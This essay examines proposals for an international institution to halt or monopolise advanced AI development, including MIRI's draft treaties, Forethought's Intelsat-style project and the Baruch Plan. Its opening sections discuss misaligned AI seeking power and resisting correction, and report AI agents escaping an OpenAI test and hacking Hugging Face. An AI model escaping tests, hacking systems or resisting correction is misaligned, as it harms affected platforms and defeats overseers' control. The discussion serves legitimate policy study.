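# International institutions as the actor that secures the exit from AI risk

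## What would it mean for an international institution to secure the AI exit?

Several plans for surviving the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give the decisive task to an international institution. In some, the institution would maintain a worldwide halt on the most dangerous AI work. In others, it would do that work itself on behalf of many states, while everyone else refrained from it. The plans rest on a belief, shared by many AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies, that a sufficiently capable system could permanently escape human control. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council ...*).

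The AI exit is the point at which humanity safely leaves the period when one failure or misuse of advanced AI could cause permanent catastrophe. Whether an international institution could secure that exit depends on what the danger is and what ending it would require.

### Why advanced AI might be dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this figure in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, adding that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

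The step from AGI to ASI could be short. AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which would then do the research better still, and so on. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. If it happened, the most capable systems could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or a few years, faster than most governments can pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

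Speed would matter less if developers could reliably choose their systems' goals. They currently cannot, and this is known as the alignment problem. Training rewards a system for what it does, whatever its reasons, so systems with many different goals can behave equally well in training and then act differently afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power and resist correction, and could do great harm without malice towards anyone.

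*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, argues that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but could not take back control from AI systems that had permanently disempowered it. Other writers fear that aligned superintelligence could allow a small group of people to rule for ever.

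In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said the three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The episode is good evidence that these conditions exist outside thought experiments. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, since the agents compromised a website and humans stayed in charge.

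Expert opinion varies widely. In the 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that the outcome of human-surpassing AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. The case for a powerful institution requires only that the probability of an extremely bad outcome be high enough to justify creating one. Scher and colleagues consider 10 per cent easily enough, but someone who puts the probability at one in a million will find most of what follows excessive.

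### Two ways the danger could end

Convergence Analysis, in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, calls the goal existential security. The chance that AI destroys humanity or its prospects would have to be negligible, either for ever or for as long as people need to plan carefully what comes next. This is a demanding standard because small risks accumulate. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63 per cent over a century. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Even an expected 500 years, at a constant rate of risk, leaves roughly an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe in any given century.

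One form of exit is a worldwide halt, which the institution maintains until people know how to build the technology safely. The halt has to be worldwide because a partial one would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another developer caught up.

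A halt also becomes harder to enforce over time. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and on past trends the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 59,000 over ten years. A ban on very large training runs would cover fewer and fewer of the dangerous ones, until ordinary computers were enough to carry them out. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI methods as well as the use of chips. Even so, the halt becomes an exit only if there is progress while it lasts. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a consensus that alignment methods work for ASI, a years-long record of solving such problems in the field, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

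That last condition resembles the other form of exit, a controlled project that builds advanced AI and then keeps the world safe. As long as everyone else stays out, the project has no close competitor and can slow down at dangerous moments. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. Once the project had an aligned superintelligence, it could use its lead to detect and stop anyone building a dangerous one.

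The choice between a halt and a controlled international project depends largely on how hard alignment is. If a careful developer could solve it with an extra year or two, the project looks attractive because it would end the danger sooner and bring the benefits of the technology. If nobody is close to solving it, the project would build the same uncontrollable system that a company would have built. Scher and colleagues hold the second view. A halt tends to fail when someone outside the institution cheats successfully, whereas a controlled project can fail because of its own engineers or governors, even if every outsider obeys.

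### Securing the exit as opposed to advising on it

A securing actor is the body whose own decisions and actions bring about the exit. Existing international bodies on AI do less than this. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion among states. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

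The panel studied the Hugging Face break-in and published a brief on its causes. It had no power to make OpenAI suspend its tests, and the General Assembly never intended it to have any. An institution securing the exit would have needed that power and would have had to use it before the agents got out.

No international institution exists to secure the exit from AI risk. The closest historical design is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international authority that would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it.

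The actor that secures the exit could be either a verifier or a sole developer. A verifier checks whether others keep agreed limits on AI and builds no frontier AI (the most advanced kind) itself. A sole developer is the only one allowed to build frontier AI. A halt calls for a verifier, while a controlled project calls for a sole developer. With a sole developer, someone would also have to check that nobody else was building frontier AI.

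Either would depend on underwriting states, whose money, intelligence, sanctions or force back the institution's decisions. It can be hard to separate the institution from these states. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a council that begins with just the United States and China would govern the halt, and member states would apply the pressure. If the United States and China detect, judge and punish a violation, they are the ones securing the exit, even if they act in the institution's name.

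### What the institution would need

Four requirements follow from the job: legal authority, technical capacity, enforcement reach and a decision procedure.

Legal authority is the right to bind states and companies, for example by forbidding a training run or entering a data centre. Without it, a government that never signed the treaty, or that withdrew after giving proper notice, could build whatever it liked without breaking any rule, and inspectors might know which building to visit but have no right to enter it.

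The technical capacity an institution needs depends on its design. A verifier has to work out what thousands of chips are computing. Without that skill, it would certify a data centre as serving customers while the owner trained a forbidden model there. A sole developer has to build frontier AI and align it. It would fall behind an illegal rival if it lacked the talent or the chips, and it would cause the catastrophe itself if it didn't know how to align the AI it built.

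Enforcement reach is the ability to make a violator stop, even a powerful one. It would fail if an institution ruled correctly but nobody carried out the ruling. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing, though they think either might risk war if it could see that the other had an intelligence explosion under way.

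A decision procedure settles who votes, how much each vote counts and how quickly the institution must decide. It must decide within the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to get from breaking the rules to a dangerous AI system. A council fails if it deliberates for eight months when the violator needs five, or if the accused can veto the finding. If decisions are too easy to pass, one member can control the institution alone.

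Designers of such an institution usually start from four existing or past bodies:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material, to check that states do not divert it to weapons.
- CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states, most of them European, fund and govern together.
- Intelsat began as an intergovernmental organisation that built and owned the first global communications satellite network.
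- The UN Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member state, unless one of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoes the decision.

### Why an international body, and the main doubt about it

The case for having an international body secure the exit begins with the race to develop AI, though a company or a single government could also try and would probably move faster. A developer who believes AI is dangerous may still keep building it, because stopping would let someone less careful take the lead. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: one side may lose, the fear of losing may start a war, and haste may lead both to neglect safety until they lose control of the technology. Neither government can safely stop just because it trusts the other to do the same. If each had good evidence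 that the other had stopped, or if both had a stake in a single project, they would have much less reason to hurry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should race hard, because a healthy lead would give it time for safety work at the critical moment and a strong position to negotiate a safety regime afterwards. This is a serious argument, since a country with no lead has no time to be careful. But Rendall and colleagues doubt two of its assumptions, that China would do nothing while it lost the race and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

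It also matters who ends up in charge. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. If a company ran the project, that power might fall to its chief executive or largest shareholders, under rules that nobody designed for governing people. If one state ran it, a leader with authoritarian ambitions would face few outside checks. If several governments had real control, they could block one another. Two company heads, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, made a similar point at the Security Council when they asked the world to make sure that no single company or country holds the power of AI.

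Legitimacy is the remaining attraction, but it conflicts with feasibility. People are more likely to accept a decision about their survival if their own government had a part in it. Forethought agrees that a UN-led project would do best by that standard, but prefers a smaller coalition of democracies because a UN project would be harder to set up and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council. It admits that such a coalition would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It also lists drawbacks of any multinational project, including bureaucracy, slower decisions and more people from whom a spy could steal the technology.

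The main doubt is that international institutions have only the power that states lend them. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports. He had no power to compel them. Two months earlier, at the Security Council meeting that Amodei and Altman addressed, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had rejected any "new global governance structure" that would constrain AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, insisted that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

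Supporters of a strong institution mostly accept that its power would be borrowed from states, and argue about what it would take for states to lend it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. It may, but states can also withdraw their support when their reasons for giving it change. The United States backed Intelsat partly for Cold War reasons, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* attributes the organisation's privatisation in 2001 to the loss of that motive, together with pressure from competitors. A halt on AI might have to last for decades, through many changes of government in every state that supported it.

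## Which published plans give the task to an international authority?

The most detailed plans are two draft treaties for a worldwide halt, both connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a proposal for a joint AGI project led by the United States. Other plans include earlier schemes, lighter treaties and several proposals, from the autumn of 2026, for a bargain between the United States and China. In all the detailed plans, member states would punish violations. The plans differ more on who would look for violations and who would decide whether one had occurred.

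### An agency to run the halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. They offer the draft as an illustration and call most of its numbers guesses.

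The draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), much like the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Every member state would have one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which would meet at least once a year to set policy and the budget. A 15-member Executive Council would handle urgent business. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always sit on it and the Conference would elect the other ten, but no member would have a veto. A Technical Secretariat, under a director-general chosen by the council, would do the daily work. All member states would pay for the agency, on a scale derived from the UN's.

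The ISIA would be a verifier with wide powers. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it first and show the agency the code. The run could go ahead if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. Members would have 120 days to move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into declared sites, where the agency would monitor them continuously. If it couldn't tell what some of the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chip factories that it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A division of the Secretariat would classify research on AI algorithms and chip design as controlled or banned. The director-general could tighten a limit immediately if it suddenly looked too loose, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council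 approved it.

On paper the agency would be a strong regulator, able to decide whether a data centre may run, but it could not use force itself. After finding a violation, the council could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. It would rely on states to carry them out. The draft also allows a state with credible evidence that someone is building ASI to act alone as a last resort, without waiting for a recommendation, provided that it publishes its reasons. The council would review the action only afterwards.

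The treaty would have no end date. Amending its main text would require the consent of every party, so a single government could block the ban's repeal. But a majority of the council could raise the numerical limits on the Secretariat's proposal, which could loosen the halt considerably without repealing it. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but during those months it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would remain a lawful target for Protective Actions afterwards. Leaving would therefore be nearly useless to a government that wanted to build ASI, as long as the other parties were willing to enforce these terms.

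### The same halt, run by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's researchers changed their minds within months about which institution to propose. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The agreement that Scher and colleagues later published keeps many of the ISIA treaty's articles, often word for word, but replaces the agency with a coalition of member states. The coalition has two organs: an Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body.

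The council can take active steps only if all its members agree, and any member can veto the technical body's actions. The members also fund the coalition's regular budget. They may invite other states to join a debate and may share sensitive information with them, but those states get no vote unless the council expands.

The later agreement also moves much of the checking from the agency to governments. Member states monitor the chips, a job the ISIA treaty would have given to the agency's own staff, and the technical body coordinates them. A training run between the two thresholds needs written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be on site. The two countries also interview AI researchers and supply the auditors who work inside high-risk organisations. The ISIA would have kept the details of declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation,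 whereas the Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to both governments to support their separate verification.

Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for these changes. They believe each government will insist on checking the other itself, whatever an agency reports. No international body has ever had an intelligence service good enough to reassure them both, and they think the technical body doesn't need one, because any state that understood the danger would already be spying on its rivals. They also want to be able to change the rules quickly as AI changes, which is easier with two governments than with fifteen. Their models include the nuclear missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's compliance.

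This realism weakens challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to suspected secret sites. Under the ISIA treaty a majority of the council could order one, but the later agreement requires the whole council to consent, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The later agreement would therefore bind other countries more tightly than it binds the two most likely to build ASI. To check on each other, those two would rely on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and the inspectors posted at declared sites. Both drafts also let the inspected state approve the members of a challenge inspection team, though from lists prepared in advance.

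The technical body would keep some power of its own. It could order a pause in a training run that showed worrying capabilities, and it would have to approve any movement of AI chips. Its director-general would have the same 30-day emergency power as the head of the ISIA. But either Washington or Beijing could overrule any of these decisions, and together they could dismiss the director-general.

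Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it regards itself as bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

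The halt would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The suggested conditions include progress on alignment and strong controls on misuse, and leaders might add others, such as an answer to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and admit that the halt might not last until then. Leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds ASI despite the agreement and the risk of giving up the agreement and building ASI themselves.

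### A joint project to build AGI

Proposals for a single developer of advanced AI go back to at least 2023, when Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. The three authors explicitly set aside the question of whether such a moratorium was politically feasible.

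William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, worked out a much more concrete version in January 2026, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI". It would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they are essential to the chip industry. China could become an ordinary member but not a founder, since MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join.

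In MacAskill's proposal, members would buy shares and vote in proportion to them. The United States would hold 52 per cent, enough to decide most matters, and the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be set aside for all countries in good standing, including those that never joined, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to new members. Companies could buy shares and collect profits, but could not vote. A two-thirds majority would be needed for major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI, when to deploy it and how to enforce the organisation's agreements. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty text in the appendix omits this condition. A negotiator for Japan or Germany would want it restored, because it is one of the main ways the smaller founders could restrain the United States.

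The organisation would hire one or more existing AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI with governments' money and under their supervision. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place, to get far enough ahead to slow down safely later. MacAskill recognises that this would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over how it arrives. He thinks the opportunity is limited because, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments might balk at putting that much into a single project, let alone ten times as much.

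Several provisions guard against the United States taking the AGI for itself. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founding members, so that nobody could run it unless two-thirds of them agreed.

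Members would promise not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP without the organisation's approval, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Countries outside the organisation that kept to the same limit would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. Because the proposal has nothing like MIRI's Protective Actions, a large state that could make its own chips and was willing to lose that trade could keep training above the limit. The organisation would then have to rely on its lead being big enough.

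The arrangement would be provisional, and members would have to replace it with a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill took the idea from Intelsat, which also began with an interim agreement. An interim agreement spares the founders from settling everything at the start. But if an intelligence explosion takes months, the interim rules will govern it, and the winners and losers may already be clear when members renegotiate. MacAskill describes the proposal as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and he doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research.

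### Lighter treaties and bilateral bargains

Miotti, one of the three people behind MAGIC, founded the campaign group ControlAI, which in 2024 published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to hold off superintelligence for at least 20 years. It called for an international commission to oversee AI, along with a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. Miotti's June 2026 essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), names no agency to administer the treaty. Under its proposal, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then build an agreement with other countries, each of which would police its own territory. If an outsider tried to develop superintelligence, the members would respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. ControlAI may still want a commission and have left it out because the essay is short and written for general readers.

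Miotti argues that such a pact could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the leading chips. Data centres for training AI use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. If he is right, a handful of governments could enforce most of the pact without an international inspectorate, but only while AI development depends on that equipment. Miotti thinks that may be no more than a few years.

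*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that falls between a ban and ordinary regulation. Developers could still train models above a certain size, but would have to pass audits of their models, security and governance. A network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development only if they found unacceptable risks. The network would have real power, but its members would be national institutes.

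*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) divides the work among several institutions. It starts from national regulation, which an International AI Agency would monitor and make consistent across countries. A Secure Chips Agreement would build on existing export controls to restrict the spread of advanced chips. A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies would handle development. Governments could set up one of these pieces without waiting for the rest, which makes the scheme easier to begin than MIRI's. However, no single body would be responsible for the exit, and if the partnership's AI looked dangerous, the agency would be monitoring a project run by its own most powerful members.

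In the autumn of 2026, after AI company leaders issued public warnings, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly followed in November with two articles in the online journal Just Security. The first, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026), argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the US and Chinese governments. The second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), maintains that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

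The game theory depends on that verification, since neither government can safely stop on trust alone. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require mutual trust. The reasoning is close to that behind MIRI's inspectors, but Wagman's brakes would apply when the warning signs appear, while MIRI's halt would start immediately.

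*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) focuses more on the terms of a deal. Salib argues that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. If he is right about China, Intelsat for AGI has a serious problem, because it offers China a minority holding in an organisation that the United States controls on most matters. The council that Scher and colleagues propose at least gives the two countries equal votes.

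*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that the pace of AI development be set by a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and companies. The assembly would have a better claim to speak for the world than a council of two. But it would have no inspectors, money or police unless governments supplied them, so states would still decide whether its decisions took effect.

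### Where the decisive acts fall

The plans below are the ones that describe both the rules and the means of enforcing them.

| Plan | What the institution does | Who governs it | Who enforces its decisions | What ends its mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISIA treaty (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Monitors chips, training and research; builds no frontier AI | 15-member council, mostly by majority; a conference of all members above it | Member states, by sanctions or force; the council can recommend and review | No end date; amending the main text needs every party's consent |
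| US-China coalition (Scher and colleagues) | Coordinates checks that member states carry out | The United States and China, by consensus; others may join the council later | Member states, by sanctions or force | Proof that ASI can be built safely, along with controls on misuse |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Builds AGI through contracted companies; approves or refuses other large training runs | Shareholding governments; the United States has 52 per cent | Member states, by cutting violators out of AI trade | A permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |
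| Treaty ban (Miotti) | No separate institution described | The member states | Member states, by export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence | No end condition given |

Suppose American satellites find what looks like an undeclared data centre in western China. Under the ISIA treaty, the United States would take the evidence to the agency. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy the council, a majority could order an inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the inspectors found a forbidden training run, the council could declare a violation even if China objected.

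The US-China coalition would start the same way, with the same deadlines. Then the case would go to a council on which China holds one of two votes. If China refused an inspection, the council could do nothing more, and the United States would have to decide whether its own intelligence was good enough to act on. Under Intelsat for AGI, with China outside the organisation, the members could vote that it was no longer in good standing and stop trading with it. Under Miotti's treaty, the parties would consult one another and choose their own response.

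If China then refused to shut the data centre down, under all four plans Washington and its partners would have to decide what they were prepared to do to a nuclear-armed state. The ISIA would have added an independent inspection and a formal finding, which might win other countries' support and would make it harder for the United States to act on poor intelligence. Both MIRI texts also commit members in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. That commitment has some value if the target is a small country, but it is hard to believe that Beijing or Washington would keep it during a missile strike on its own territory.

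The ISIA and Intelsat for AGI would have real powers. The ISIA could stop a declared training run and find a violation even if a great power objected. Intelsat for AGI would own the most advanced AI in the world. But both would leave the hardest tasks to states. The ISIA would depend on its members' intelligence agencies to discover hidden sites, and Intelsat for AGI would depend on host countries to secure its data centres physically. In the US-China coalition and Miotti's treaty, states would take almost every decisive action, and the institution would mainly be a set of shared rules and, in the coalition's case, an office that passes on information.

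### What the authors say about political will

The detailed plans all depend on political will that governments don't yet have. Miotti admits that there is minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation, but he replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. The better comparison is with the spread of nuclear weapons, because on Miotti's own view a single state that built superintelligence despite a ban could be fatal. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT. The nuclear record does support the more modest claim that governments can sign and keep an arms agreement while they distrust each other.

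He also points to signs of support. In the autumn of 2025, former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen backed a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits. This support is impressively broad, but the three Americans no longer hold the posts that made them influential, and neither Britain nor Canada can stop the race.

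MacAskill thinks whether the United States would join an international project depends on what American leaders come to believe about AI. If they regard it as roughly as important as electricity or the internet, the main attraction of a joint project is that others would share the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, both they and their allies would accept much more. Allies might refuse to sell the United States chips or chip-making machines, threaten to sell them to China instead, or start a rival AGI programme. He considers an international project more likely in the second case, but thinks the first case is more likely to occur. The allies' threats might not need to be very credible, he argues, because they would be asking for little and the United States would still control most of what happened. However, the smaller concessions that make the United States easier to persuade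 also leave the other members less able to respond if it behaves badly. MacAskill tries to avoid this trade-off by reserving real constraints for major decisions, but those are the provisions an American president would be most likely to strike out.

He and Scher and colleagues also agree that someone should have a plan ready in case an event suddenly changes leaders' minds. A small example of such an event came in April 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking ability. The head of the US National Security Agency said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. As Miotti recounts, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of models before their release. When Anthropic put out a scaled-back version, the administration used export controls to keep foreigners from using it. A worse shock might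 have a different effect, but this time a frightened government turned to national controls, which suggests that fear alone does not lead to a treaty. Leaders would also have to be convinced that an American superintelligence was a danger to America.

MIRI's two texts differ on whether governments should start with smaller steps. The ISIA treaty proposal advises against steps that leave AI research running, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not get clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues accept that the full agreement would require major concessions, including that the United States give up its technological lead, and they propose to reach it in stages. Governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then take more demanding steps as their concern grew. Arms control has usually developed this way, and the approach gives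 officials something to do now.

It also takes time that the agreement may not have. If the preliminary stages took three years and training kept getting more efficient at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Governments would then have to set much lower limits than those in the draft and monitor many more computers to enforce them.

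## Should the institution inspect others or be the only developer?

Under MIRI's draft treaties, inspectors would monitor other people's computers. Under Intelsat for AGI, the institution would build AGI itself, and its members would promise not to compete. Governments faced a similar choice over atomic energy in 1946, when an American panel concluded that inspection alone would not be enough and that an international body should own everything dangerous. The panel's case for a monopoly is still the most careful one, although parts of it apply much better to uranium than to AI.

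### The argument against relying on inspectors

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, was its physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, the group produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

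The consultants first tried to design a workable inspection system, and gave up. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb are mostly the same process, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that one uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, and probably even students, were working.

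They also doubted that good people would become inspectors. They thought policing and auditing would attract the sort of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads, while the best engineers would go where they could build something. The inspectors would soon know less than the people they were inspecting, and would not know how to search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

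Their main objection was that as long as nations could lawfully run plants one step from a bomb, each would have a reason to cheat, because it would fear that a rival was about to take that step.

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors on fuel leased from the Authority.

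If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, so an inspector doesn't have to judge what the mine is for. The consultants called this a "red light". It depended on some lucky facts about uranium, which is indispensable for a chain reaction, occurs in high concentrations only in special geological conditions, and had few commercial uses at the time.

The consultants acknowledged that the Authority could not have defended its plants against a host country. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized the ones on its territory, the others would have similar ones within reach.

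### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch told the delegates on 14 June 1946 that they were there to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech prophetic.

Baruch had no wish to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan considerably. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, lists the main changes. The earlier plan had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly by atomic attack. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. A survey of Soviet uranium and other resources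 would come first, while the Americans kept their bombs and gave up little. Baruch also returned mining and refining to private industry, which made violations harder to detect, because the discovery of a mine would prove nothing until someone had checked its licence and found out where the ore was going.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that every state renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, that each government punish violators under its own laws, and that the veto stay. The United States could not accept disarming first. That December, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

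Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several separate problems might have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin was determined to have a bomb. Many American officials were lukewarm about sharing theirs because they expected their monopoly to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to strike, a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. The veto took up much of the argument but hardly mattered. As Acheson and others pointed out at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the rest would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and no voting rule would settle that.

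People have drawn different lessons for AI. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the failure as a sign of how strongly states resist giving up sovereignty. The second reading is safer, because Stalin objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil as well as to foreign ownership, so a plan for inspection alone would probably have failed too. Stronger evidence for the first reading came later, when governments that had rejected the Authority agreed in 1957 to create the much weaker IAEA. But both superpowers had the bomb by then, and an agency that mainly keeps weapons from other countries is much easier for them to accept than one that takes away their own.

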